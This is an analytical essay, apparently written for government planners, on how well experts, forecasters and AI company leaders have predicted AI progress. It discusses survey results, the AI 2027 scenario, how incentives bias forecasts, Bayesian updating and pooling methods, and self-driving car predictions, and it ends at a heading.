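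A group of enthusiasts did better than the panel. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, forecast AI's progress over the year. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts with the results. Some tests have two starting points because the organisers added scores for o3, a new OpenAI model, several weeks after the survey opened.

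| Test | Score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

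These volunteers made their FrontierMath forecast months before Todd did. They predicted a higher score than Todd, for a date a year earlier, and were almost exactly right. Their least accurate forecast was on hacking. Some had assumed that companies would keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The volunteers also missed a change that would matter to a ministry planning safety work. The median volunteer gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to people with only basic training. They did better on hacking risk and on models' ability to act autonomously, giving 60% and 65% chances to increases that both happened.

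### Mathematics

The largest recorded miss was about open problems in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous one, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and people solved only one in the next 25 years. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, an OpenAI model solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

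AI progressed very quickly in mathematics between February and August 2026. In February, a group of 11 mathematicians released ten research problems as a fair test of AI, keeping their solutions secret. One of them, Lauren Williams, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was, at least for the moment, not so good at creative leaps, but that it was improving all the time. By August, a model called Astra had solved ten major open problems, though none was a Millennium problem, according to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

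In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that they settled 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open ones. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing per solution.

Experts on the LEAP panel were only slightly more accurate than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. In August and September 2025, the panel's organisers asked 277 experts when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out how rarely anyone solves these problems. One solution in 25 years implies roughly a 9% chance of another, by people or AI, in the next two years and a few months, so the median expert's 10% added very little for AI.

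Those with high forecasts often cited Google DeepMind's leader, Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Others ignored this or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Hassabis's predicted window ended in July 2026. Two months after that, a rival company solved the problem he was reportedly working on.

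Even OpenAI underestimated its own progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes the company's statement that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected more. He thought in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Todd notes that Marcus called this forecast "pure fantasy".

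Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its answers are right or wrong, which makes it easy to train on, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains. Five years before that article, OpenAI's researchers celebrated a model that scored 55% on school math problems, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. A forecaster who missed AI's improvement in mathematics since then has good reason to expect more surprises in other subjects where a computer can check the work, but less reason to expect them in running a hospital.

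Published AI researchers' forecasts have sometimes been more accurate. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers after the release of ChatGPT and found that they seemed about right overall. By then AI could write school essays, though it still couldn't fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds. But forecasts can be about right on average across such different tasks and still miss sudden progress in one of them. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, found that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

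### Company leaders

Todd concludes that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026, and only slightly. He thinks anyone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

Lists of graded public predictions seem to show the opposite. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. *2025 in AI predictions* also found that most forecasts about 2025 had overestimated AI. But these lists collect bold claims by well-known people, and modest forecasts rarely make news. Todd compares leaders' claims with the median answers of large groups, which include people who expected little. The typical forecast can therefore have been too slow even if the most prominent ones were too fast.

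How wrong Amodei was in his best-known missed forecast depends heavily on what he meant. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. He didn't say whose code or how to measure it. *2025 in AI predictions* grades the claim as false in the relevant sense and rejects simply counting lines as a measure. The claim was clearly false across the software industry that September. In October 2025 Amodei said it had become true inside Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. If he had meant only those companies, he was about a month late. Most people who heard him would reasonably have thought he meant programmers everywhere.

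Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, but programmers did start handing whole projects to agents around the end of that year. A business that had planned for agents in January 2025 would have waited about a year, and then would have gotten them only for programming. This is roughly what Todd's rule would suggest.

Elon Musk's forecasts don't fit the rule, because his dates keep moving and adding a fixed delay to them doesn't produce a usable forecast. In April 2024 he guessed that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might come that year and, if not, would come in 2026 "for sure". On 31 August 2026 he said AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Each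 time, the date was less than two years away. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares these forecasts with Musk's predictions about driverless cars and says he twice offered to bet a million dollars against Musk.

Marcus's own record on AI is mixed. He rejected Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten difficult challenges by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* grades that prediction as correct. The challenges include writing books and articles that could win a Pulitzer Prize. By September 2026 Marcus thought AI had solved approximately none of them, although he was judging a list he had helped write.

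### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public forecast of very fast progress. It describes, month by month, how companies automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers that people can check.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares how far each quantity had moved with how far the AI 2027 scenario predicted it would move by then. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary estimate was 75%, and Todd gives a range of 70% to 90%.

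A slower pace only delays the scenario. Its "takeoff", from fully automated programming to superintelligence, runs through 2027, about 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from about December 2027 to May 2029 (32 to 49 months after publication). At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to November 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later dates than this calculation gives, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought companies' computing power and research staff would grow more slowly.

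The overall figure combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The result for task length depends heavily on which version of the forecast the grader uses. Task length grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown by the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. Both figures are correct and Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose them, but a grader could quote only the one that suits their view. Naam's comparison with real research tasks inside OpenAI is less favourable to the forecast than either figure.

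Todd points out that the scenario showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that its timeline was earlier than their median forecast. A pace of 70% to 90% therefore reflects better on their forecasting than it sounds.

Most of these scorers have a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, Todd graded his own forecasts, and Epoch AI wrote its review of the 2025 survey with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey. They published the numbers, including their own errors, so readers can check the arithmetic. Readers can less easily check whether the questions were a fair sample, because people who expect AI to improve quickly wrote many of them.

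### Growth, jobs and revenue

Forecasts that AI would not yet have much effect on the overall economy have been accurate. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while, and in October 2026 he could see no large effect on GDP or employment. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who said AI would get much better very fast were clearly correct, which makes it more puzzling that AI has not brought growth, job losses or changes in daily life.

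This forecast took little skill, because economies rarely change dramatically in two years. It also does little to separate optimists from sceptics, since Todd expected a normal economy in 2026 even though he thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

National totals can also hide changes in one occupation. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. AI may not be the only cause. However, Marcus's *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* cites reporting from summer 2026 that large employers were adding staff again, in some cases because AI had proved costly or limited.

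In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known mistaken forecast about jobs. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. A health ministry that had followed his advice would have made a shortage worse and couldn't have corrected the mistake quickly, because radiologists take many years to train.

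Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) reports two reasons Hinton now gives for his error. When AI makes it cheaper to read a scan, hospitals order more scans, so demand for radiologists needn't fall. He had also based his picture of the job on a former student who disliked talking to people and only read scans, whereas most radiologists do much more. Hinton was less wrong about the technology, since by his count American regulators have approved around a hundred AI systems for reading scans. His mistake was to predict how many people hospitals would employ directly from what the technology could do.

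Revenue, by contrast, has grown faster than even enthusiasts expected. The volunteers in Epoch AI's review predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already months old. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would only double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Tripling from there would have produced only $19.2 billion.

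Some forecasts for 2026 were also too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by Todd's figures. But Todd thinks his own median forecast for the leading companies together, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. The volunteers overestimated how much the public would worry. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

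### Dates for AGI

A planner would like to adopt the AGI date of the people who forecast the last few years best. The tournament's organisers ran a similar test, comparing participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The correlation was close to zero, for AI and for the other threats. Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a weak link, but the accurate forecasters clearly didn't share one view of the long run.

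Epoch AI found much the same among its volunteers. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that high scores are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is. One of the main disagreements between Lifland and Erdil is how strong that evidence is.

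A forecast can also be right about why AI will improve and still give a date that soon looks wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when developers would have it. Her model put AGI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, credits her with predicting that more computing power would drive the AI boom, but judges her date about 20 years too late. That verdict compares her forecast with newer ones, and since AGI hasn't arrived, we don't yet know which is closer.

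Older predictions give more reason for caution. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. People most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

Today's expert dates fall in the same range. The median for LEAP's experts was 24 years ahead, and the AI researchers' latest median for HLMI was 18. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the recent shift in survey dates reflects real evidence or this old habit. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because if researchers had always placed HLMI 20 years away, their date would have moved one year later each year. Instead it moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 survey and the latest one. Habit could still help explain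 why so many experts choose dates about 20 years away.

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

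## How much weight should a confident company forecast get against expert doubt?

A company leader's confident forecast deserves some weight, but usually far less than the leader's confidence suggests. Leaders know things about coming AI systems that outsiders don't. But many would predict early dates even if transformative AI were decades away, because such predictions attract money and people who start AI companies tend to be those who expect AI to change the world. A planner has to estimate how much more likely a leader is to make the forecast if it is true than if it is false.

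### What company leaders know, and what they stand to gain

Company leaders see new models early and know which research methods are starting to work. They also decide how much computing power to buy, so a forecast about their own company is partly a plan. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company organised its work around dates such as its March 2028 target. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd's review for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, rates company leaders as the group with the best view of the next generation of AI, and among the most accurate about recent progress.

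They also have a lot to gain from forecasting early dates. Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a public offering that, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, would value it at $2 trillion. Its prospectus describes "Powerful AI" that can outdo top human experts in nearly every cognitive field. An investor who thought this was 30 years away would pay much less for the shares. Early dates also help with recruitment, since a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 has a reason to join now. A government that expects AGI within its own term is also more likely to ask the companies what the rules should be.

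Company leaders' forecasts can be skewed toward early dates even when the leaders are sincere. Someone who thought AGI was a century away would probably not have founded a company to build it, or stayed long in charge of one. So the people who run these companies would mostly believe in early dates even if those dates were wrong.

A leader can also gain by sounding milder. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* describes how both men softened their warnings about job losses as their companies prepared to sell shares. Altman said he was delighted to have been wrong about entry-level office jobs. This may have been an honest revision, because the large job losses hadn't appeared. But since incentives can push a leader's claims in either direction, a planner can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount of hype from everything a chief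 executive says.

If private knowledge explained most of the leaders' confidence, other insiders should be similarly confident. LEAP's experts include technical staff at the leading AI companies, yet Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, rarely statistically significant, between the forecasts of the panel's industry members and those of its computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This is an imperfect test because many people in industry never see an unreleased model. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, offers more direct evidence. It identifies nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected powerful AI so soon, although many employees expected it only somewhat later. Both sources predate METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had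 sped up, and the staff may have changed their minds since.

It is often unclear how confident a company leader was. Amodei wrote in a 2024 essay that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic cited that essay when it announced its March 2025 recommendations to the US government, but wrote that it *expected* such systems by early 2027. In the formal submission, it wrote only that they *could* emerge that soon, but added that they would be built during the current administration. Redwood Research interprets the claim about the current administration as a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029, and the early 2027 prediction as a probability of roughly 50%. A planner who hears "Anthropic expects AGI by early 2027" may therefore think the company was more certain than it was.

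### What outside experts know, and what they stand to lose

Most academics will keep their jobs whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2078, which makes them more independent than a chief executive. They understand the technology, but they usually see new systems only after release, and an expert on one kind of algorithm may never have studied the overall pace of progress. 80,000 Hours points out that in 2022 published researchers expected AI to start writing simple Python code in about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Academics also have some interests of their own, since a professor who has spent 20 years on a rival method would not want large language models to make it unnecessary.

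Superforecasters have a good record on events a few months or years away, mostly in politics and economics. There is much less evidence that they can forecast technologies without precedent, and most of them don't follow AI closely. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. The next year, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record and more knowledge of AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030, using the same definition. ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, and people join Samotsvety partly because they are interested in AI, so the gap doesn't show that knowing more about AI makes a forecaster more accurate. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh technical knowledge against forecasting skill.

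Prominent sceptics have public positions to defend. Marcus published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and it would be embarrassing for him to retract that claim now. LeCun's argument that language models can't reach human-level intelligence also supports the alternative design he has proposed. The evidence may have led both men to their positions, just as it may have led Amodei to his. But a planner would expect Marcus to sound doubtful in almost any year, so should learn little from hearing his doubts again.

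### A forecast as evidence

The *likelihood ratio* makes this reasoning exact. It is the probability that someone would make a statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. To update on the statement, a planner converts their starting probability that it is true into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back into a probability.

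Suppose a ministry gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within six years, and then a company leader predicts that it will. The ministry thinks the leader would make this prediction with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. The starting odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.7 = 1.36. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.34, or a probability of 0.34 ÷ 1.34, so the confident forecast raises the ministry's estimate by only five percentage points, to about 25%. If the leader would predict AGI within six years regardless of the facts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ministry shouldn't change its estimate at all.

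Nobody can measure the 0.7, so it helps to try other values. At 0.5 the answer is 32%, and at 0.9 it is 21%. The leader's sincerity doesn't affect the calculation. If a leader would predict early AGI on any evidence, the prediction is equally uninformative whether they believe it or are trying to sell something.

The same leader would provide much stronger evidence by saying AGI was far away. On the original figures, the probability of the leader *not* saying "soon" is 0.05 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it isn't. That ratio of one to six would cut the ministry's estimate from 20% to 4%. For a well-known sceptic, doubt is the less informative message. If the sceptic would express doubt with probability 0.95 when AGI is distant and 0.8 when it is near, another doubtful article would lower the ministry's estimate only from 20% to 17%, while a sudden change of mind would be much stronger evidence.

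For this reason, Redwood Research's doubts about Anthropic's date carried more weight than the usual sceptic's. The researcher who raised them thought that society was badly unprepared and that AI had about a 20% chance of taking over within ten years, so an early date would have helped his case. He still gave powerful AI by early 2027 only about a 6% chance. He based his doubts partly on a trend that turned out to be too slow. The trend implied that AI would manage three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, but METR reported that result in May.

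Statements that seem to go against a company's interest can still be uninformative. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors that new models might develop too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Companies selling shares routinely list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted the warning whether or not the company thought the risk was likely.

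Precise, checkable claims are better evidence than interviews. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) accepts specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, because more safeguards there prevent false statements. It advises against putting much trust in Amodei's unscripted remarks. Suppose a company would publish a particular measurement with probability 0.9 if AGI were near and 0.3 if it were not. Seeing that measurement published would raise the ministry's estimate from 20% to 43%, a far larger change than an interview could justify.

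### Three leaders are not three witnesses

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all named early dates. If each statement had a likelihood ratio of 1.36 and the three were independent, the ministry would multiply its odds by that ratio three times, raising its probability from 20% to 38%.

The three leaders' forecasts are far from independent. Their companies read the same papers, hire from the same small group of researchers and build similar models on similar chips. All three men gain from predicting early dates, and each knows what the others have said. Once one leader has said "soon", a second is likely to agree whether or not AGI is near, perhaps with probability 0.97 if it is and 0.92 if it isn't. On those figures, the second statement raises the ministry's probability that AGI is near only from 25% to 26%.

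The doubters' views are not independent of each other either. Hundreds of panelists who have read the same few surveys and looked at the same METR graph supply much less evidence than hundreds of independent forecasters would. Even the case for taking company leaders seriously has fewer sources than it seems, because Todd wrote both the 80,000 Hours review and the October 2026 scoring of forecasts that describe the leaders as only moderately too optimistic.

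A planner who wants a second opinion should look for someone with different information or incentives. METR's evaluators partly qualify because they saw confidential data at Anthropic and don't profit from its share price, but much of what they saw came from Anthropic's own records. A researcher who had left the company and sold all their shares would also qualify.

### Combining a leader's number with a panel's

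Sometimes a planner has two probabilities for the same event and needs one. The simplest method is to average them. If a leader says 60% and an expert panel says 10%, the average with equal weights is 35%.

The main alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*. The leader's 60% converts to odds of 1.5, and the panel's 10% to odds of 0.111. Their product is 0.167, and the square root of that is 0.41, which is a probability of 29%. For unequal weights, the planner raises each set of odds to the power of its weight before multiplying. With a quarter of the weight on the leader, the combined odds are 1.5^0.25 × 0.111^0.75 = 0.213, a probability of about 18%.

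| Weight on the leader | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 35% | 29% |
| One quarter | 22.5% | 18% |
| One tenth | 15% | 13% |

Averaging the two forecasts makes sense when the planner thinks that either the company or the expert basically understands the situation and the other doesn't, but can't tell which. Each forecast's weight is then the probability that its source is the one who understands. This suits a dispute over whether current methods can reach AGI at all, where a compromise between the two views may not describe any possible outcome.

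The geometric mean makes more sense when both forecasters are careful people who have weighed good evidence differently. It gives more weight to extreme forecasts, as an example from Adamczewski shows. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean is 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the arithmetic mean only falls to 5.05%, though that expert now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean falls to 1.0%.

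That sensitivity is a weakness if the extreme forecaster is overconfident. An adviser who says 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever anyone else thinks. Adamczewski couldn't apply the method directly to the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because for nearly every year many of the individual curves were practically at 0% or 100%. When he first limited the probabilities to a narrower range, the result resembled the ordinary average only once that range was about 10% to 90%. He considered that a drastic correction, so taking the ordinary average of the survey's probabilities amounts to heavily discounting its most confident respondents.

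Neither pooling method can produce a probability higher than both forecasts, and sometimes the right answer is higher. If two forecasters start at 20% and each independently finds evidence that triples the odds, both will report 43%. A planner who knows that they started at 20% and that their evidence is independent should triple the starting odds twice, which gives 69%. Pooling is safer when the planner can't tell how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps, as is usually the case with AI.

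The choice of weights usually matters more than the choice of method. In the table, cutting the leader's weight from a half to a quarter lowers the average by 12.5 points, while changing the method at equal weights lowers it by six. Given the incentives, a quarter seems easier to defend than a half when a leader offers no supporting data, though this is a judgement. Forecasts can be pooled only if they are for the same event, so a leader's 60% for Nobel-level models inside a data centre can't be combined with a panel's 10% for AI that outperforms professionals in every office job.

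### Stretching the stated delay

A planner can also correct the date directly. Todd's rule multiplies the stated delay by one to three, so six months becomes six to 18 months.

Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code is a useful test. A Redwood Research author took the midpoint of Amodei's three to six months, 4.5 months, and charitably read the forecast as being about Anthropic alone. When Amodei declared success there, the author thought AI was writing only about half of the code that Anthropic's staff added to its software. He expected the forecast to come true nine to 15 months after Amodei made it, or two to 3.3 times the midpoint. Todd's rule gives 4.5 to 13.5 months, which is only a little too short. Daring Fireball's blogger had saved the forecast expecting to laugh at it, but a year later his *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei was wrong only in oversimplifying.

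Applied to the leaders' current forecasts, the rule gives much wider ranges.

| Forecast | Stated delay | Stated date | Date if the delay triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: Nobel-level models (January 2026) | 1–2 years | By January 2028 | Between January 2029 and January 2032 |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher (October 2025) | 2 years 5 months | March 2028 | January 2033 |
| Hassabis: AGI (May 2026) | About 3–4 years | 2029 or 2030 | About 2035 to 2038 |

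Even the latest of these dates is before 2039. LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by that year, assuming it arrives this century. A planner would have to multiply the wait Hassabis forecast by six to eight to reach the panel's median of 2050, and some of that increase would reflect the panel's different definition.

There is little reason to trust the rule over such long periods. It summarises 18 months in which AI improved unusually fast, and it leaves out the worst failures, promises that never come true, because they have no delay to multiply. It also fails when a leader keeps renewing the promise, as Musk has done with self-driving cars. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI is an early test of the rule at a delay of about two years. Redwood Research proposes declaring the forecast wrong in July 2027 if AI still clearly can't automate AI research, scientific work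 done on a computer, or most remote office jobs. Tripling the delay would give the forecast until about 2031 to come true.

### Weighting by track record

A planner could instead give more weight to whoever has been right before. In principle, each forecaster's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what actually happened. A Redwood Research author guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit" on the code forecast, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. A planner who had trusted them equally would then give Amodei about a third of the weight. If Amodei were the forecaster at 60% and the Redwood author the one at 10%, the weighted average would fall from 35% to about 27%.

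This method can greatly exaggerate one group's weight if several results have the same cause. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four of the AI achievements that surprised both groups. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together would give the experts about 65 times the superforecasters' weight. But the four surprises probably had a single cause, and counting them as one typical surprise gives the experts a little under three times the weight, which is much more believable.

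A good short-term record may also be weak evidence that a forecaster is right about AGI, since the tournament found a near-zero correlation between accuracy and long-run views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that volunteers who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher test scores, so test results can be evidence for or against their view but don't settle it. A planner should adjust weights a lot for forecasts about next year's models and only slightly for forecasts about 2040.

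### Spending and bets

Anyone can make a confident forecast, so it seems natural to look at how companies spend their money. Sarma and colleagues point out that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Today's companies could lose enormous sums if AI disappoints.

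Large investments don't require a high probability of success. If reaching AGI first would be worth ten times what a company spends, the spending pays off on average at any probability above 10%. A company may also invest to keep a rival from getting there first, or because it has few other attractive uses for its cash. Ordinary demand for chatbots and coding tools may justify some of the data centres. The companies that spend the most also tend to name the earliest dates, so a planner who treats the forecast and the spending as separate evidence may be counting the same belief twice.

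Promised spending is weaker evidence than money already spent. The Business Times puts Anthropic's commitments at over $500 billion, and Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts its commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion. Yet Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in hand, by Zvi's reading. The commitments are stronger evidence if it would cost Anthropic a lot to cancel them or sell the computing power to someone else.

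Spending can also help make a forecast come true. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers adopted it as a schedule because anyone who fell behind would lose to competitors. If a confident forecast of AGI attracts money and researchers, it may bring AGI closer even if the leader who made it had no special knowledge. A planner should therefore expect a somewhat earlier date, and should reconsider if investors lose interest.

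Bets are useful because they require people to state a date and a test. But a million dollars means little to Musk, so his failure to accept Marcus's million-dollar bet reveals almost nothing about what he believes. That is a lot of money for most academics, so Marcus's willingness to risk it is better evidence that he means what he says, though he could still be wrong.

Another problem with bets on AGI is that money may be worth less to the winner if AGI arrives. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance would normally expect to gain $600 − $400 = $200 from an even-money bet of $1,000 on it. If they think money will be half as useful after AGI, the bet is worth $300 − $400, a loss of $100, so they could turn it down and still expect AGI. Prediction markets have the same problem, and questions about distant dates also tie up traders' money for years. Sarma and colleagues warn that when few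 people trade on such a question, a rich participant with a stake in AI could move the price.

### Should informed people who disagree move toward each other?

Philosophers study a simpler version of this problem, which they call peer disagreement. Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends, equally reliable in the past, who each work out their equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers. On this *conciliatory* view, a peer's different answer is evidence that you may have made a mistake.

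Defenders of the *steadfast* view reply that how well someone has judged the evidence is what matters. Thomas Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that a person who has reasoned correctly needn't give up a conclusion just because a peer who has reasoned badly disagrees. But the person who made the mistake usually feels just as sure of having reasoned correctly.

Company leaders and outside experts aren't peers in this sense, since they have different evidence and different reasons to fool themselves. Both sides still have reason to adjust their forecasts. A professor who knows that Amodei has seen unreleased models should expect AGI somewhat earlier than the public evidence alone suggests, and Amodei, knowing how much he has staked on early AGI, should expect it somewhat later than seems right to him. More discussion won't necessarily resolve their disagreement,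 though. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists argued for months and still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI.

A planner also learns less from a panel if every panelist shifts toward the group's median before answering, because the answers are no longer separate judgements. Forecasters can avoid this by giving one forecast based on their own reading of the evidence and another that takes other people's views into account. In the 80,000 Hours review, Todd gives some weight to every group of forecasters and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that many experts doubt. But he says he mostly prefers to work from the evidence about AI itself.

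A ministry seldom has enough expertise to justify sticking to its own view when others disagree, so it mainly has to decide whom to trust. It can follow the conciliatory philosophers' advice to judge people's reliability without relying on the claim in dispute. If one of Christensen's friends announced a share larger than the whole bill, the other could reject it because both know that's impossible. AGI by 2028 isn't absurd in that way, so a ministry shouldn't decide that Amodei is unreliable simply because he expects it. It can give his view less weight because of his incentives and because he claimed success too early on the code forecast, and it can give the researchers' view less weight because of their answers about Python. It should settle on those weights before it looks at how each side's date would affect its budget.

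## What happened to the predictions about self-driving cars?

Most companies that promised self-driving cars by about 2020 missed their dates by years, and some gave up. But driverless taxis did arrive, and in 2026 Alphabet's Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in about 15 American cities. No car can yet drive itself everywhere, and driverless cars still account for a tiny share of all driving.

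Engineers grade automated driving by level. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road. At level 4 it needs no human driver within a set area and under set conditions, and at level 5 it can go anywhere a person could drive.

### Google and the carmakers

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could use self-driving cars. That meant 2017 at the latest. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix, so Brin's prediction was about three years too early.

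Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a fully autonomous vehicle "in commercial operation in 2021" for a taxi or ride-sharing service. It never launched one, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. In November 2017, General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began carrying the public in San Francisco in 2022. The next year, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and GM suspended the service. It closed the service permanently in December 2024.

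In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as met. Brooks chose the list to illustrate hype, and he doesn't count a taxi as driverless if people help it remotely. A more lenient grader might have passed one or two forecasts, but the overall result would still be very poor.

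### Musk's forecasts

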